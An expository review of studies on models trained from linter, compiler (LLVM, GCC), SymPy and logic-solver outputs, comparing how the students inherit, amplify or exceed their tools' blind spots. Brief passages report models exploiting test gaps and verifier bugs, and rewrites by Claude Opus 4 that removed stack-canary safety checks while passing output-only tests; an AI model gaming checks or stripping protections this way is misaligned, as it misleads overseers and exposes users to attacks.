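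For one of their two tests, the engineers had a person check the reference fix for each of 389 errors from real projects and correct it where necessary. The checked fixes are a more trustworthy reference than a repeat lint scan. But the test covers only the kinds of error in the training data, so it doesn't measure how the model handles errors that the tools miss or already fix.

### Alerts that arrive while a model is writing

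A linter can also influence a model's code without training, if the model receives the linter's alerts while writing. Lunghi and colleagues tested this with a method called Steering. A program runs Semgrep after each line the model writes. If Semgrep raises an alert, the program deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and some advice to the prompt, and has the model continue from there. The prompt tells the model to ignore any advice that conflicts with the task.

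The models often followed Semgrep's advice even when it conflicted with the task. One benchmark asks for web servers that accept connections from any network address, so that tests can reach them from outside their container. Semgrep flags this setting as a risk. The models removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule fired and the model's unguided program had worked.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models, the share of working servers on this benchmark fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. Successful attacks also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because attackers could no longer connect to some of the servers. The share of servers that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

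Steering did help on a benchmark whose tasks tend to trigger analyzer alerts, raising the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticize and revise its own code without an analyzer achieved 63.5%, but took much more computation.

The result also depended on whether the model could carry out the fix. One rule flags "eval", a Python function that runs text as code, and replacing it often means restructuring the program. Steering led DeepSeek to a secure, working program in 21 of 33 cases and broke none. With the older Qwen2.5-72B, it solved 2 of 63 cases and broke 23.

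The broken servers show how responding to a false alarm can damage a working program, though they aren't an example of inheritance. A training score like the one in BitsAI-Fix could reward the same change, since the server code is still valid and the alert is gone. The benchmark's functional tests revealed the problem because they could no longer connect to the server.

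## Language models trained to imitate a compiler

A compiler makes far fewer outright mistakes than a linter, because the program it produces almost always behaves like the original. Its blind spots are mostly missed optimizations, where the output works but is larger or slower than necessary.

Several teams have trained models to reproduce a compiler's optimizations. The models made errors that a compiler doesn't make, such as inventing instructions, and there is little evidence that imitation alone taught them optimizations the compiler lacked. Some later models, which were rewarded for producing faster code, beat the compiler on part of their tests.

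### Intermediate code and optimization passes

LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler framework, translates a program into an intermediate representation (IR), a simple low-level language. It then improves the IR in a series of steps called passes. One pass, instcombine, applies thousands of rules that replace short groups of instructions with simpler ones, a technique called peephole optimization.

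The three lines below negate a number x twice and save the result. They are simplified from an example in *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2023).

```
%a = sub i64 0, %x
%b = sub i64 0, %a
store i64 %b, i64* @out
```

Negating a number twice gives the same number, so instcombine leaves one line:

```
store i64 %x, i64* @out
```

Programmers usually pick a setting that runs a fixed sequence of passes, such as -O3 for speed or -Oz for the smallest code, instead of choosing passes one by one. A fixed sequence misses some optimizations because the best passes and their best order differ from program to program.

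Compilers miss other optimizations because no pass has a rule for them. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes code that shifts the binary number 100 right by x places and keeps only the last digit. That digit is 1 only when x is 2, so the compiler could replace both steps with a test of whether x equals 2. LLVM didn't do this until developers added a rule.

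Gaps like this are easy to overlook because the program still works. Italiano and Cummins (2025) point out in *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs* that compiler testing has mostly checked for incorrect code, and less often for poor performance.

### Learning from a search that beats -Oz

Cummins and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose passes for LLVM. The labels came from an automatic search that tried many lists of passes on each of a million functions and kept the list that left the fewest IR instructions. The search compiled each function about 37,000 times on average. The model was therefore trained to imitate this search, which does better than the compiler's default setting.

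Given a new function, the student outputs a list of passes and LLVM runs them. Only LLVM rewrites the code, so the student cannot introduce errors of its own. The team tested the student on 100,000 functions that were not in the training data.

| | Functions smaller than with -Oz | Functions larger than with -Oz | Overall reduction in instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 6,764 | 0 | 5.03% |
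| Student | 4,136 | 526 | 3.01% |
| Student, using -Oz where it does better | 4,136 | 0 | 3.52% |

The student achieved 60% of the search's gain without any trial compilations. It chose plain -Oz slightly more often than the search did (94.3% of functions against 93.2%). It beat the search on 710 functions, usually by a small margin. On one of them, the search tried 26,000 lists and got the function down to 14 instructions, while the student's list got it down to 13.

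In those 710 cases the student corrected a miss by the search, but it didn't add anything to LLVM, because every list it writes runs rules that LLVM already has. If no pass has a rule for the shifted 100, choosing different passes won't supply one.

In *Meta Large Language Model Compiler*, Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with more data and a model already trained on source code, this time aiming to make the compiled file smaller. Their 13-billion-parameter model produced smaller files than the compiler's -Oz setting in 61% of 2,398 test cases and larger ones in 12%, for an overall reduction of 4.88%. On a separate set of 500 programs, the 7-billion-parameter version achieved 77% of the gain from the search.

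The larger search also showed that the compiler can be wrong. The team ran 1.7 million of the lists from the search on 164 small programs with built-in tests, and 9.85% of the lists caused an error during compilation or when a program ran. It removed those lists before training so that the model would not learn from any that save space by breaking the program.

*Compiler-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning for the same kind of task and reported an average of 8.46% fewer instructions than -Oz across seven datasets. The 3.01% from 2023 came from different test programs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

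### Writing the optimized code directly

The 2023 student also learned to write out the code that its chosen passes would produce. This was only a training exercise, but without it the student's reduction on a validation set fell from 4.95% to 4.15%.

On the 100,000 test functions, the student model's code matched LLVM's character for character 68.4% of the time. Another 21.9% of the time it compiled but differed from LLVM's, and 9.7% of the time it didn't compile. Most of the compilation failures were type errors, such as using an integer where the code needed a true-or-false value. In one case, the student dropped a single character while copying a 493-character string.

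The model's code could compile and still be wrong. One function cut a 64-bit number down to its last 8 bits. LLVM replaced the whole calculation with its result, and the model did the same but got the result wrong. In another function, the model deleted a loop that never ends for some inputs, which changes what the program does.

Cummins and colleagues then trained a separate model to imitate any one of 60 passes, with 10,000 examples of each. Each prompt contained a piece of IR and the name of the pass to apply. The model's output matched LLVM's exactly in 73.7% of cases and compiled in 82.3%. The average BLEU score was 0.846. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, and identical texts score 1.

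The model learned many passes almost perfectly, and the team explains two of its failures. One involves a pass that renames variables using a code calculated from the name of the file's module. The prompt didn't include that name, so the model made up a code. More training examples would not fix this, but adding the name to the prompt might. The Error Prone networks had a similar problem with double-checked locking, where the relevant declaration was outside their input.

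The other failure was in instcombine, where the model had all the information it needed. In the double negation example, it correctly removed both subtractions but then stored 0 instead of x. The output compiles and has a high BLEU score despite this error.

The 2024 models were also trained to imitate the compiler. The best version wrote code that compiled in 95.6% of cases, but only 20% of its outputs matched LLVM's exactly. The task was harder than in 2023 because it used random lists of up to 50 passes and allowed much longer programs, so the lower match rate doesn't mean the newer model was worse at imitating the compiler.

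### One pass, tested on a wider range of code

Fang and Mukhanov (2024) narrowed the task to only instcombine in *Towards LLM-based optimization compilers*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100,000 short blocks of assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions, taken from the test suites for the LLVM and GCC compilers. They tested the fine-tuned model on more blocks from those suites and on 24,000 blocks from programming contests and public code.

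| | Compiler test suites | Contests and public code |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to LLVM's output | 50% | 37% |
| Compiles | 66% | 64% |
| Behaves like LLVM's output on test inputs | 54% | 52% |

Across the three sources of the wider set, the exact-match rate fell sharply, to between 27% and 39%, while the rate of correct behavior hardly changed. If every exact match also behaved correctly, the share of blocks on which the student's code differed from LLVM's but still worked rose from about 4% to about 15%. Fang and Mukhanov don't report whether those alternatives were better than LLVM's code, worse or equally good.

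Most departures from LLVM's output were mistakes. On the wider set, the student differed from LLVM on 63% of blocks, and only about a quarter of those outputs worked. In a sample of 1,000 outputs that failed to compile, just over half contained a wrong instruction name, often one that doesn't exist, such as "movr". A shortage of examples can't fully explain these errors, because the student got the instruction "stur" wrong 24% of the time even though it appeared 21,277 times in the training data.

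The student did not inherit these errors, since LLVM's output contains no invented instructions. Fang and Mukhanov suggest that fine-tuning ties a model so closely to the compiler's behavior that the model generalizes poorly. They compared the student with GPT-4o, which had only three examples in its prompt. GPT-4o matched LLVM less often (23%), but its code compiled more often (87%) and worked slightly more often (54%). But GPT-4o is a different, more capable model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Llama 2 could not do the task at all before training.

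Their study includes one clear case where LLVM missed an optimization. LLVM used five instructions for a function that stores the number 5 in an array, while an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, needed only three. The model trained on LLVM's output wrote code for the same function that didn't compile.

### Whether imitation alone can beat the compiler

Exact-match scores measure how often a model reproduces the compiler's output, so even better code counts as a mismatch. In the 2023 study, 21.9% of outputs compiled but differed from LLVM's. Some of these might be improvements, but nobody checked. A proper test needs to show that the model's code behaves like the original and runs more efficiently than the compiler's version.

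Shypula, Yin and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *Learning to Superoptimize Real-world Programs*. They first trained a small model on about 20,000 functions to turn unoptimized code into GCC's -O3 output. In a second stage, the model generated its own versions. Whenever one passed the correctness checks and was estimated to run faster than GCC's version, it replaced GCC's version in the training data.

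The final model beat GCC on 5.9% of 3,129 test functions. This was more than five times the rate of the model trained only on GCC's output, which therefore beat GCC on fewer than 1.2% of the functions, or at most 36. Even that number depended on choosing the best of ten attempts at each function. The models sometimes exploited gaps in the tests or bugs in the programs that verified equivalence, so the team reviewed the reported improvements by hand.

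*SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that looks more favorable to imitation. The study gave 23 language models C programs along with GCC's -O3 output and asked for faster assembly. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLM Compiler, which had been trained on compiler output but not to make code faster, produced an average speedup of 1.34 times. Only 59.5% of its programs passed their tests, and the rest counted as no speedup. But its training data came from LLVM, so it may have been applying LLVM's optimizations to GCC's code. In that case, it would have found optimizations that GCC missed, but none beyond LLVM's own.

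### Models rewarded for faster code

*LLM-VeriOpt*, by Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), is the closest test of whether a reward can make a student model outperform its teacher. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on instcombine's output, using only examples that a program called Alive2 had proved correct. They needed this filter because, they note, instcombine quite often produces code that Alive2 can prove is wrong. In the last stage, they stopped using instcombine's output as a target and instead rewarded the student for code that Alive2 could prove equivalent to the original and that had a shorter estimated running time.

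By the same estimate, the student's code was faster than instcombine's on 20.1% of the 4,386 test functions, slower on 22.6% and tied on the rest. Fang and colleagues think reinforcement learning probably produced the gains. But they don't report how often the student beat instcombine before the last stage, so we can't tell how many of the gains came from the new reward.

Beating instcombine is also easier than beating LLVM. Some of the student's improvements resemble those made by other LLVM passes, which simplify branches or remove unnecessary uses of memory. Those passes normally run alongside instcombine, so LLVM would probably have found some of these improvements too. A comparison with the full -O3 sequence would show how many of them LLVM misses.

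The student also missed optimizations that instcombine makes. For one function, instcombine worked out the answer, −159, in advance, while the student left seven arithmetic instructions for the program to run. Fang and colleagues suspect that the reward discouraged the student from doing arithmetic, which language models of this size do poorly. Leaving the calculation in place is safer than writing a wrong number, as the 2023 student did in a similar situation.

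Wei and colleagues rewarded their model, SuperCoder, for measured speed instead of an estimate. The reward was the speedup of its code over GCC's -O3 output, or zero if the program failed any test. Training raised the average speedup from 1.10 to 1.46 times, and the share of programs that passed their tests from 61.4% to 95.0%. Ordinary supervised training on the untrained model's best attempts did nearly as well, at 1.39 times. Choosing training targets faster than the compiler's output seems to have mattered more than the training method.

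SuperCoder still depends on the compiler. When its prompt contained only the C program, without GCC's assembly, it produced no code that compiled.

Some speedups may also come from removing safety checks. GCC can add a "stack canary", a check that detects certain memory errors before an attacker can exploit them. Wei and colleagues examined rewrites by Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, that had passed all their tests, and found that roughly a quarter had removed this check. The tests compare only a program's outputs, so a rewrite can pass without it. The researchers don't report how often SuperCoder removed the check.

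The strongest evidence that language models can find rules LLVM lacks comes from *LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't train a student on LLVM's output. It gave a language model code that LLVM had already optimized and asked it to improve the code. Alive2 checked each proposal, and if it was wrong, the model received a counterexample and tried again. The system found 62 missed optimizations in eleven months. LLVM's developers confirmed 28, and another 13 had already been fixed. Giving the same optimized code to a student trained only on LLVM's output would test imitation much more directly than exact-match scores do.

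Developers can turn such discoveries into new compiler rules, which would also improve any training data the compiler produces later, but writing a good rule is harder than finding one example. In a 2026 study, Xu and colleagues asked coding agents to add 19 missing optimizations to LLVM. The agents used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer ones have since replaced. No agent matched the human developers on both correctness and the range of programs improved. In the shifted 100 example, one agent's rule covered the reported case but missed a closely related pattern, with numbers such as binary 1111, that the developers' rule handled.

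## Models trained on integrals solved by SymPy

The compiler studies needed programs such as Alive2 to check whether rewritten code still did the same thing. Integrals are much easier to check, so researchers can usually tell whether a model has solved a problem that its tool could not.

SymPy is a free computer algebra program that manipulates formulas exactly instead of approximating them with numbers. It fails on many functions that do have an integral. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a model only on problems that SymPy had solved. The model solved some problems that SymPy could not, but on the main test of whether it could go beyond SymPy, it solved far fewer problems overall than SymPy did. Most of the shortfall seems to come from the kinds of problem in the training set. A later model trained on SymPy's individual steps did slightly better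 than SymPy.

### Finding an integral and checking it

Integrating a function f means finding a function F whose derivative is f. The integral of 2x, for example, is x² plus any constant. Differentiation follows a few rules that always work, but integration is much harder. A full description of the Risch algorithm, which modern methods build on, takes more than 100 pages. Some functions, such as e^(x²), have integrals that can't be written in terms of the usual functions.

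A program checks a proposed answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original function. The two can be equal even if they look different, so the program has to simplify their difference to zero. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, notes that no program can do this for every pair of expressions, though it is often straightforward in practice.

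When SymPy fails on an integral, it usually returns no solution, sometimes because it times out. Lample and Charton dropped these integrals from the training data, so their model had almost no wrong labels to copy. Any blind spots it inherited from SymPy came from the missing problems.

### Forward and backward generation

Lample and Charton generated training problems in three ways. One of these, the forward generator, builds a random function with up to 15 operators and uses SymPy to integrate it. If SymPy succeeds, the function and its integral become a training pair.

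The backward generator builds a random function F, differentiates it to get f, and stores f as the problem and F as the solution. This requires no integration, so the data can include problems that SymPy cannot solve.

The third generator uses integration by parts. If F and G are random functions with derivatives f and g, then

∫ F·g dx = F·G − ∫ f·G dx

If the data already contains the integral on the right, the generator can calculate the one on the left and add it.

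The generators produce problems and solutions of very different lengths. Forward problems average 19 symbols and their solutions 50, while backward problems average 70 symbols and their solutions 21. Integration by parts produces short problems with fairly short solutions.

### What the student solved and what it missed

SymPy solved 30% of the problems from the backward generator. The student trained only on forward problems solved 17.2% of them when allowed 50 attempts at each, and 10.9% when allowed one.

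Lample and Charton don't report how many problems the student solved that SymPy did not, but the totals limit that number. Out of 1,000 problems, SymPy would fail on 700 and the student would solve 172. Even if SymPy failed on all 172, the student would still fail on 528 of SymPy's 700 failures, or 75%. Regardless of which 172 problems the student solved, it would fail on at least 128 of the 300 that SymPy solved. The student would fail on 828 problems in total, compared with SymPy's 700, so this is a case of amplification.

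The model also failed differently from SymPy. Davis points out that it always produces an answer, even for a function whose integral can't be written in elementary functions. For such a function, SymPy returns no answer, but the model returns a wrong one, and the error goes unnoticed unless someone checks.

Still, the student did achieve some coverage expansion. Lample and Charton list seven functions that it could integrate and SymPy could not. One of them is

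x²(tan²x + 1) + 2x·tan x + 1

The student's answer was x²·tan x + x, which we can check by differentiating. The derivative of tan x is tan²x + 1, so the product rule gives 2x·tan x + x²(tan²x + 1) for the first term. The second term adds 1, and the sum is the original function.

This problem is hard for a program that integrates one term at a time, because the first two terms have an integral in the usual functions only when added together. A student model that has learned what the product rule produces can recognize the whole pattern. Lample and Charton don't explain why SymPy failed here, so this is only a plausible reason.

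### Why the student fell short of SymPy

The same kind of network, trained on different problems, solved nearly all of the backward test. The table shows the share of problems solved with 50 attempts.

| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward only | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
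| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The model trained only on backward problems acts as a control. It solved 99.7% of the backward test, so those problems were not too hard for the network, and the forward-trained model's failures on them came from its training data.

They may not all have come from SymPy's blind spots. The backward-trained model didn't depend on SymPy's ability to integrate, yet it solved only 27.5% of the forward problems, all of which SymPy had solved. It failed on simple functions such as x⁵·sin x. Lample and Charton attribute this to expression length. A model trained on backward problems learns that integrating makes an expression shorter, while one trained on forward problems learns the opposite, so each does badly on the other's test.

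The by-parts results fit this explanation. The by-parts generator doesn't need SymPy to integrate either, but its problems are about as short as the forward ones, and the forward-trained model solved 88.9% of them. However, Lample and Charton don't report SymPy's score on the by-parts test. If SymPy can solve most of those problems, the model's score is little evidence of whether it inherited SymPy's blind spots.

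SymPy is only one reason long problems are rare in the forward data. The generator also starts from fairly short functions, and *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2023) explains that longer random functions often have no elementary integral, meaning one built from the usual functions. To isolate SymPy's effect, researchers could find random functions that a stronger program can integrate but SymPy can't, and add them to the training data of one model but not another. Nobody appears to have done this.

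Training on problems from all three generators removed nearly all of the gap. The share of backward problems solved rose from 17.2% to 99.7%, while the forward score fell by only two points. Lample and Charton didn't test a model trained on just the forward and backward problems together, but the backward problems account for the improvement on the backward test, since training on them alone gave the same score.

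### Blind spots in the test problems

If Lample and Charton had tested the forward-trained student only on held-out forward problems, it would have scored 96.2% and looked almost perfect. In the earlier cases, tool-labeled test sets hid errors because the labels were wrong. Here the labels are right, but the test set hides errors because it includes only problems SymPy can solve.

Near-duplicates probably also raise the scores when the test and training problems come from the same generator. Barket and colleagues report an analysis by Piotrowski and colleagues, who looked for test problems that also appeared in the training data, ignoring differences in constants and signs. By this standard, 35% of the forward data, 75% of the backward data and 24% of the by-parts data was unique. The overlap casts doubt on the 96.2% score, but not on the drop to 17.2%.

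The backward generator has its own biases. On 500 backward problems, Lample and Charton's model solved 99.6%, while Mathematica, a commercial computer algebra program, solved 84.0% within 30 seconds per problem. Davis objects that these problems were mostly very long functions with much shorter integrals, a narrow class. He argues that on random complicated functions, the model would almost always give a wrong answer, while Mathematica would give up or time out.

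He also describes a class of problems that the generators almost never produce:

∫ [sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x))] dx

The expression in brackets always equals 1, so the answer is x. Lample and Charton simplified the expressions in their training data, which removed examples like this. Charton confirmed to Davis that the system didn't simplify problems before solving them and would have failed on this one. This blind spot comes from how the researchers cleaned the data, since a program that simplifies first can solve the problem easily.

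### Learning SymPy's steps

Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024), in *AlphaIntegrator*, trained a model on the steps of SymPy's solutions instead of the final answers. They generated about 5 million random functions and ran them through the part of SymPy that integrates step by step. They then added more solutions using integration by parts, which brought the total to 42.5 million steps.

Each training example contains an expression, the part of it to change, the rule to apply and any details the rule needs. For instance, given the integral of cos(x + tan 2 + e), the student should propose replacing x + tan 2 + e with a new variable y. A separate program, the symbolic engine, carries out the replacement and returns the integral of cos y. The student then chooses the next step. The engine rejects any proposed rule that doesn't apply, and the search tries another suggestion. The process ends when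 no integral sign is left.

The student was tiny, with 10 million parameters, but it outperformed SymPy on 10,000 held-out problems.

| Solver | Problems solved | Average expressions explored per solution |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaIntegrator | 87.3% | 12.9 |
| SymPy | 83.3% | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini (1,000 problems) | 65.5% | Not applicable |

SymPy had 120 seconds per problem and AlphaIntegrator had 10. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, usually picked a suitable method but made sign or arithmetic errors.

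The student failed on 12.7% of the problems and SymPy on 16.7%. Even if SymPy also failed on every problem the student missed, those problems would make up only 76% of SymPy's failures, so the student solved at least 24% of the problems that SymPy missed.

Some of this lead may come from the extra training data. SymPy failed on one in six test problems, even though every problem came with solution steps. The paper doesn't explain this, but the added by-parts problems are a likely source of the failures, because their steps didn't come directly from SymPy solving them. If so, the training data also contained problems that SymPy couldn't solve, and the model wasn't limited to learning from SymPy's successes.

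Ünsal and colleagues also used the student's successes to look for bugs in SymPy, and reported several to its developers. They give three examples:

- SymPy couldn't integrate 1/cos x, because its search for simple trigonometric integrals didn't cover that form.
- It couldn't integrate x·cosh x, because its rule for integration by parts didn't try this case.
- For cos(2x)·tan x, it rewrote cos(2x) as cos²x − sin²x but didn't rewrite tan x as sin x/cos x, which would have made part of the problem easy.

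In the last two cases, SymPy had the necessary method but didn't use it in the right place. This helps explain why training on single steps works. When SymPy fails on a problem, it can't supply a final answer for the dataset, but the steps needed to solve that problem may appear in its solutions to thousands of others. A student model can learn when each step is useful and combine the steps in a new order. It still can't use a rule that the engine lacks, just as the models that chose compiler passes couldn't add a new optimization to LLVM.

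Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model on 2 million pairs of functions and integration rules from SymPy's runs, then used it to guide SymPy's search. According to *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026), SymPy could then solve problems it had failed on before. Barket, England and Gerhard (2025) report in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* that the search became six times smaller and the program 2.28 times faster. They add that the model doesn't support hyperbolic functions and still falls short of more advanced solvers, partly because it relies on a fixed set of rules.

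### Errors on easy problems

A model can solve problems that its tool can't and still fail on very simple ones. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the version of Lample and Charton's model trained on all three generators. It correctly integrated 30·cos(39x), but its first answer for 17·cos(83x) was sin(83x)/17 instead of 17·sin(83x)/83. It also integrated 26x⁴² correctly but gave 8x⁴³ for 88x⁴² instead of 88x⁴³/43.

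Welleck and colleagues put random whole numbers up to 100 into simple functions and measured how often the model failed. Ünsal and colleagues later ran similar tests on AlphaIntegrator.

| Function (a and b are random numbers) | Direct model, first answer wrong | Direct model, all 10 answers wrong | AlphaIntegrator, failed with 5 candidates per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·ln(bx) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
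| a·x⁴² | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| a·e^(bx) | 30.3% | 20.8% | 6.2% |
| a·sin(bx) | 29.7% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| a·cos(bx) | 28.2% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| a·tan(bx) | 24.2% | 17.4% | 14.1% |

The direct model never failed on the logarithm, where it only has to copy the numbers into a template. The other functions in the table require dividing one number by another, which the model hadn't fully learned. AlphaIntegrator leaves the arithmetic to the symbolic engine, and Ünsal and colleagues think this is the main reason it does better. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because Ünsal and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for the random numbers, but the direct model's scores are identical to those Welleck and colleagues obtained with numbers up to 100.

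The direct model also often failed on sums of functions it could integrate separately. It integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly, but for their sum it answered x²⁰⁵/205. When Welleck and colleagues tested sums of two such powers of x, its first answer was wrong 85% of the time. It also did worse on longer functions, with a wrong first answer for 1.6% of functions with up to 15 operators, the range used in training, and for 59% of functions with 35.

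More attempts helped, but in many of the failures the model assigned a high probability to a wrong answer. In one test with e^(bx), when none of its 500 candidates was right, the model still gave its first answer an average probability of about 94%.

Few of these errors can come from SymPy's blind spots. Adding two integrals or dividing by 83 is routine for a computer algebra program, and the training data contained correct examples of both. These errors are new, like the instructions invented by models trained on compiler output.

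### Newer models on altered problems

The brittle model was a small network from 2019, trained only on generated mathematics, so its failures don't show what current models can do. In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) tested much stronger general models in a similar way. They took 100 university-level problems, 30 of them integrals, and produced 35,368 problems by changing numbers, adding symbols or inserting complicated expressions equal to 1.

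| Solver | Original problems | Changed numbers | Inserted expressions equal to 1 | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without code | 95% | 72.6% | 84.7% | 78.5% |
| o4-mini, without code | 95% | 78.1% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o, without code | 40% | 32.3% | 9.3% | 16.8% |
| SymPy | 100% | 65.2% | 21.9% | 39.2% |

SymPy's perfect score on the original problems was expected, because the researchers had used computer algebra to check those problems when choosing them. The inserted expressions include sin² + cos², which Davis's example also uses. GPT-4o, from 2024, failed on most of the problems with inserted expressions, while the two 2025 models solved around 80%, far more than SymPy. Stronger models have since replaced those two.

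None of these models learned mathematics only from SymPy's answers, so their lead over SymPy doesn't measure how much a model inherits from the tool that trained it. Shalyt and colleagues found that the computer algebra service WolframAlpha gave a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to one altered limit problem. This kind of failure is rare in the integration data, and differentiation would expose a wrong integral before it entered a training set. Limits have no equally simple check, so a model trained on limits computed by a tool could inherit the tool's wrong answers as well as its gaps in coverage.

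## Models trained on the answers of logic solvers

A logic solver's answers are almost always right, but it runs out of time on hard problems and gives no answer, so its blind spots are the problems it leaves unsolved. SymPy also left many integrals unsolved, in some cases because it had no rule for them, whereas a logic solver that times out usually has every rule it needs and would finish with more time.

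Researchers have trained small models on solvers' answers and tested them on problems that the solvers had not finished. The models solved 83% of these problems in one study and 33% in another, but the problems closely resembled the training problems. One model did much worse on problems that looked different, even though the solver could answer them.

### Temporal logic and the solver Spot

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how a system behaves over time, and engineers use it to specify and check hardware. The formula

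□(r → ◇g)

means that at every step (□), if there is a request r, then a grant g comes at that step or later (◇). A trace is an endless sequence of steps that records which variables are true at each one. This trace satisfies the formula:

(r) (g) (¬r)^ω

This trace has a request at the first step, a grant at the second and no requests after that. The symbol ¬ means "not", and ω marks a step that repeats forever. Many other traces satisfy the formula, including one with a grant at every step and one with no requests.

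In *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020) trained a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to read a formula and write a trace that satisfies it. The solver Spot produced the training answers by converting each formula into an automaton, a kind of flow chart that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, and reading one trace off it.

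The team built formulas by joining patterns picked at random from 55 that are common in practice. They added patterns until the formula was too long, had more than eight patterns, was unsatisfiable (no trace could satisfy it) or took Spot more than a second to solve. This produced about 1.66 million pairs of formulas and traces. The time limit stopped this process in 37% of cases, so many training formulas were close to the limit of what Spot could solve in a second.

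### Exact matches and correct answers

On held-out formulas, the student wrote exactly the same trace as Spot in 69.1% of cases and a correct trace in 96.8%. Spot returns only one of the many correct traces, and which one it returns depends on how it builds and searches the automaton. If the student had learned only to imitate Spot, its answers would usually be wrong when they differed from Spot's. They differed on 30.9% of the formulas, and about 90% of those different answers were correct. By contrast, when the output of Fang and Mukhanov's compiler model differed from LLVM's, it was usually wrong.

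The student model had therefore learned a lot about which traces satisfy a formula. It did not outperform Spot, which had a correct answer for every formula in this test.

Some of the student's success may also come from a shortcut, which is to answer with a trace in which nothing happens. Many patterns have the form "if this happens, then that must follow", and such a trace satisfies all of them. For one of the two sample formulas in the paper, keeping every variable false forever is a correct answer. Hahn and colleagues don't report how often this shortcut would work, so we can't tell how much of the 96.8% it could explain.

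A student can also fail because it learns a misleading pattern from its training answers, even if every answer is correct. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) trained a similar model on a set of random formulas from the 2020 study, and it gave correct traces for 98.2% of the test formulas. They then renamed the variables in the training pairs so that they first appeared in the same order in every trace. The renamed answers were still correct, but a model trained on them was right on only 34.1% of the test formulas, probably because it relied on the order of the names. A network designed to treat variable names as interchangeable reached 98.2% with the same renamed data.

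### Formulas that Spot did not finish

Hahn and colleagues also tested the student on 5,704 formulas that Spot had failed to solve in 60 seconds. These formulas combined the same kinds of patterns as before but could be up to twice as long as those in training. The student gave a correct trace for 83% of them, taking 15 seconds on average. Some of the remaining formulas may be unsatisfiable, in which case no trace could be correct.

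This is coverage expansion on a large scale, but Spot's method may have made the formulas harder to solve than necessary. Spot builds an automaton for all the traces that satisfy a formula, which can become enormous when the formula joins many patterns, while the student needs to find only one trace. A solver that looks for a single trace directly might also have solved many of these formulas.

The unfinished formulas also looked much like the training formulas. The same type of model was much less accurate on random formulas of similar size, which Spot had solved.

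| Test formulas for the pattern-trained student | Did Spot solve them? | Student correct |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out formulas built from the training patterns | Yes | 96.8% |
| Longer formulas built from the training patterns | Not within 60 seconds | 83% |
| Random formulas | Yes | 38.5% |

The form of the training formulas therefore limited this model more than Spot's time limit did. On the random formulas, the model answered 38.5% correctly but matched Spot's exact answer on only 0.5%. Hahn and colleagues argue that this gap shows the model had learned the logic rather than patterns in Spot's answers. But it was wrong on more than 60% of formulas that Spot could solve.

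Another of their tests suggests that these failures come from the training data rather than the network. The student trained on joined patterns solved 40 of 80 patterns from three other published collections, while a student trained on random formulas solved 69.

Every version of the model failed on one short formula, which requires a variable a to stay true until each of the four combinations of b and c has appeared. A correct trace can include all four combinations in its first four steps. One version produced a trace with only two of them, one of which was repeated. The versions could mostly solve a simpler formula with two conditions instead of four.

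### Circuits built by Strix

Finding a trace is much easier than reactive synthesis, in which a solver has to design a circuit that meets an LTL specification whatever inputs arrive. For example, two processes might share a printer. The specification could require that the circuit never grants both requests at once and that it eventually grants every request:

□¬(g₁ ∧ g₂) ∧ □(r₁ → ◇g₁) ∧ □(r₂ → ◇g₂)

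In *Neural Circuit Synthesis from Specification Patterns*, Schmitt, Hahn and colleagues (2021) trained a model on circuits that the solver Strix had built for such specifications. For this specification, the model produced a circuit that alternates between the two grants regardless of the requests. The circuit is correct and is the smallest possible solution.

Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *NeuroSynt*. They broke 1,075 problems from SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis solvers, into patterns and recombined the patterns into new specifications. They gave Strix 120 seconds to solve each one, then trained a student model with about 15 million parameters on 600,000 of the results.

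| Test problems | Same circuit as Strix | Correct circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out problems from the generator | 38.6% | 84.2% |
| Generated problems larger than those in training | 10.2% | 57.7% |
| Generated problems on which Strix timed out | No circuit to match | 33% |
| SYNTCOMP problems no larger than those in training | Not reported | 65.8% |
| All 1,075 SYNTCOMP problems | Not reported | 34.8% |

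On the held-out problems, about three quarters of its circuits that differed from Strix's were correct, so this model too had learned to do more than imitate Strix.

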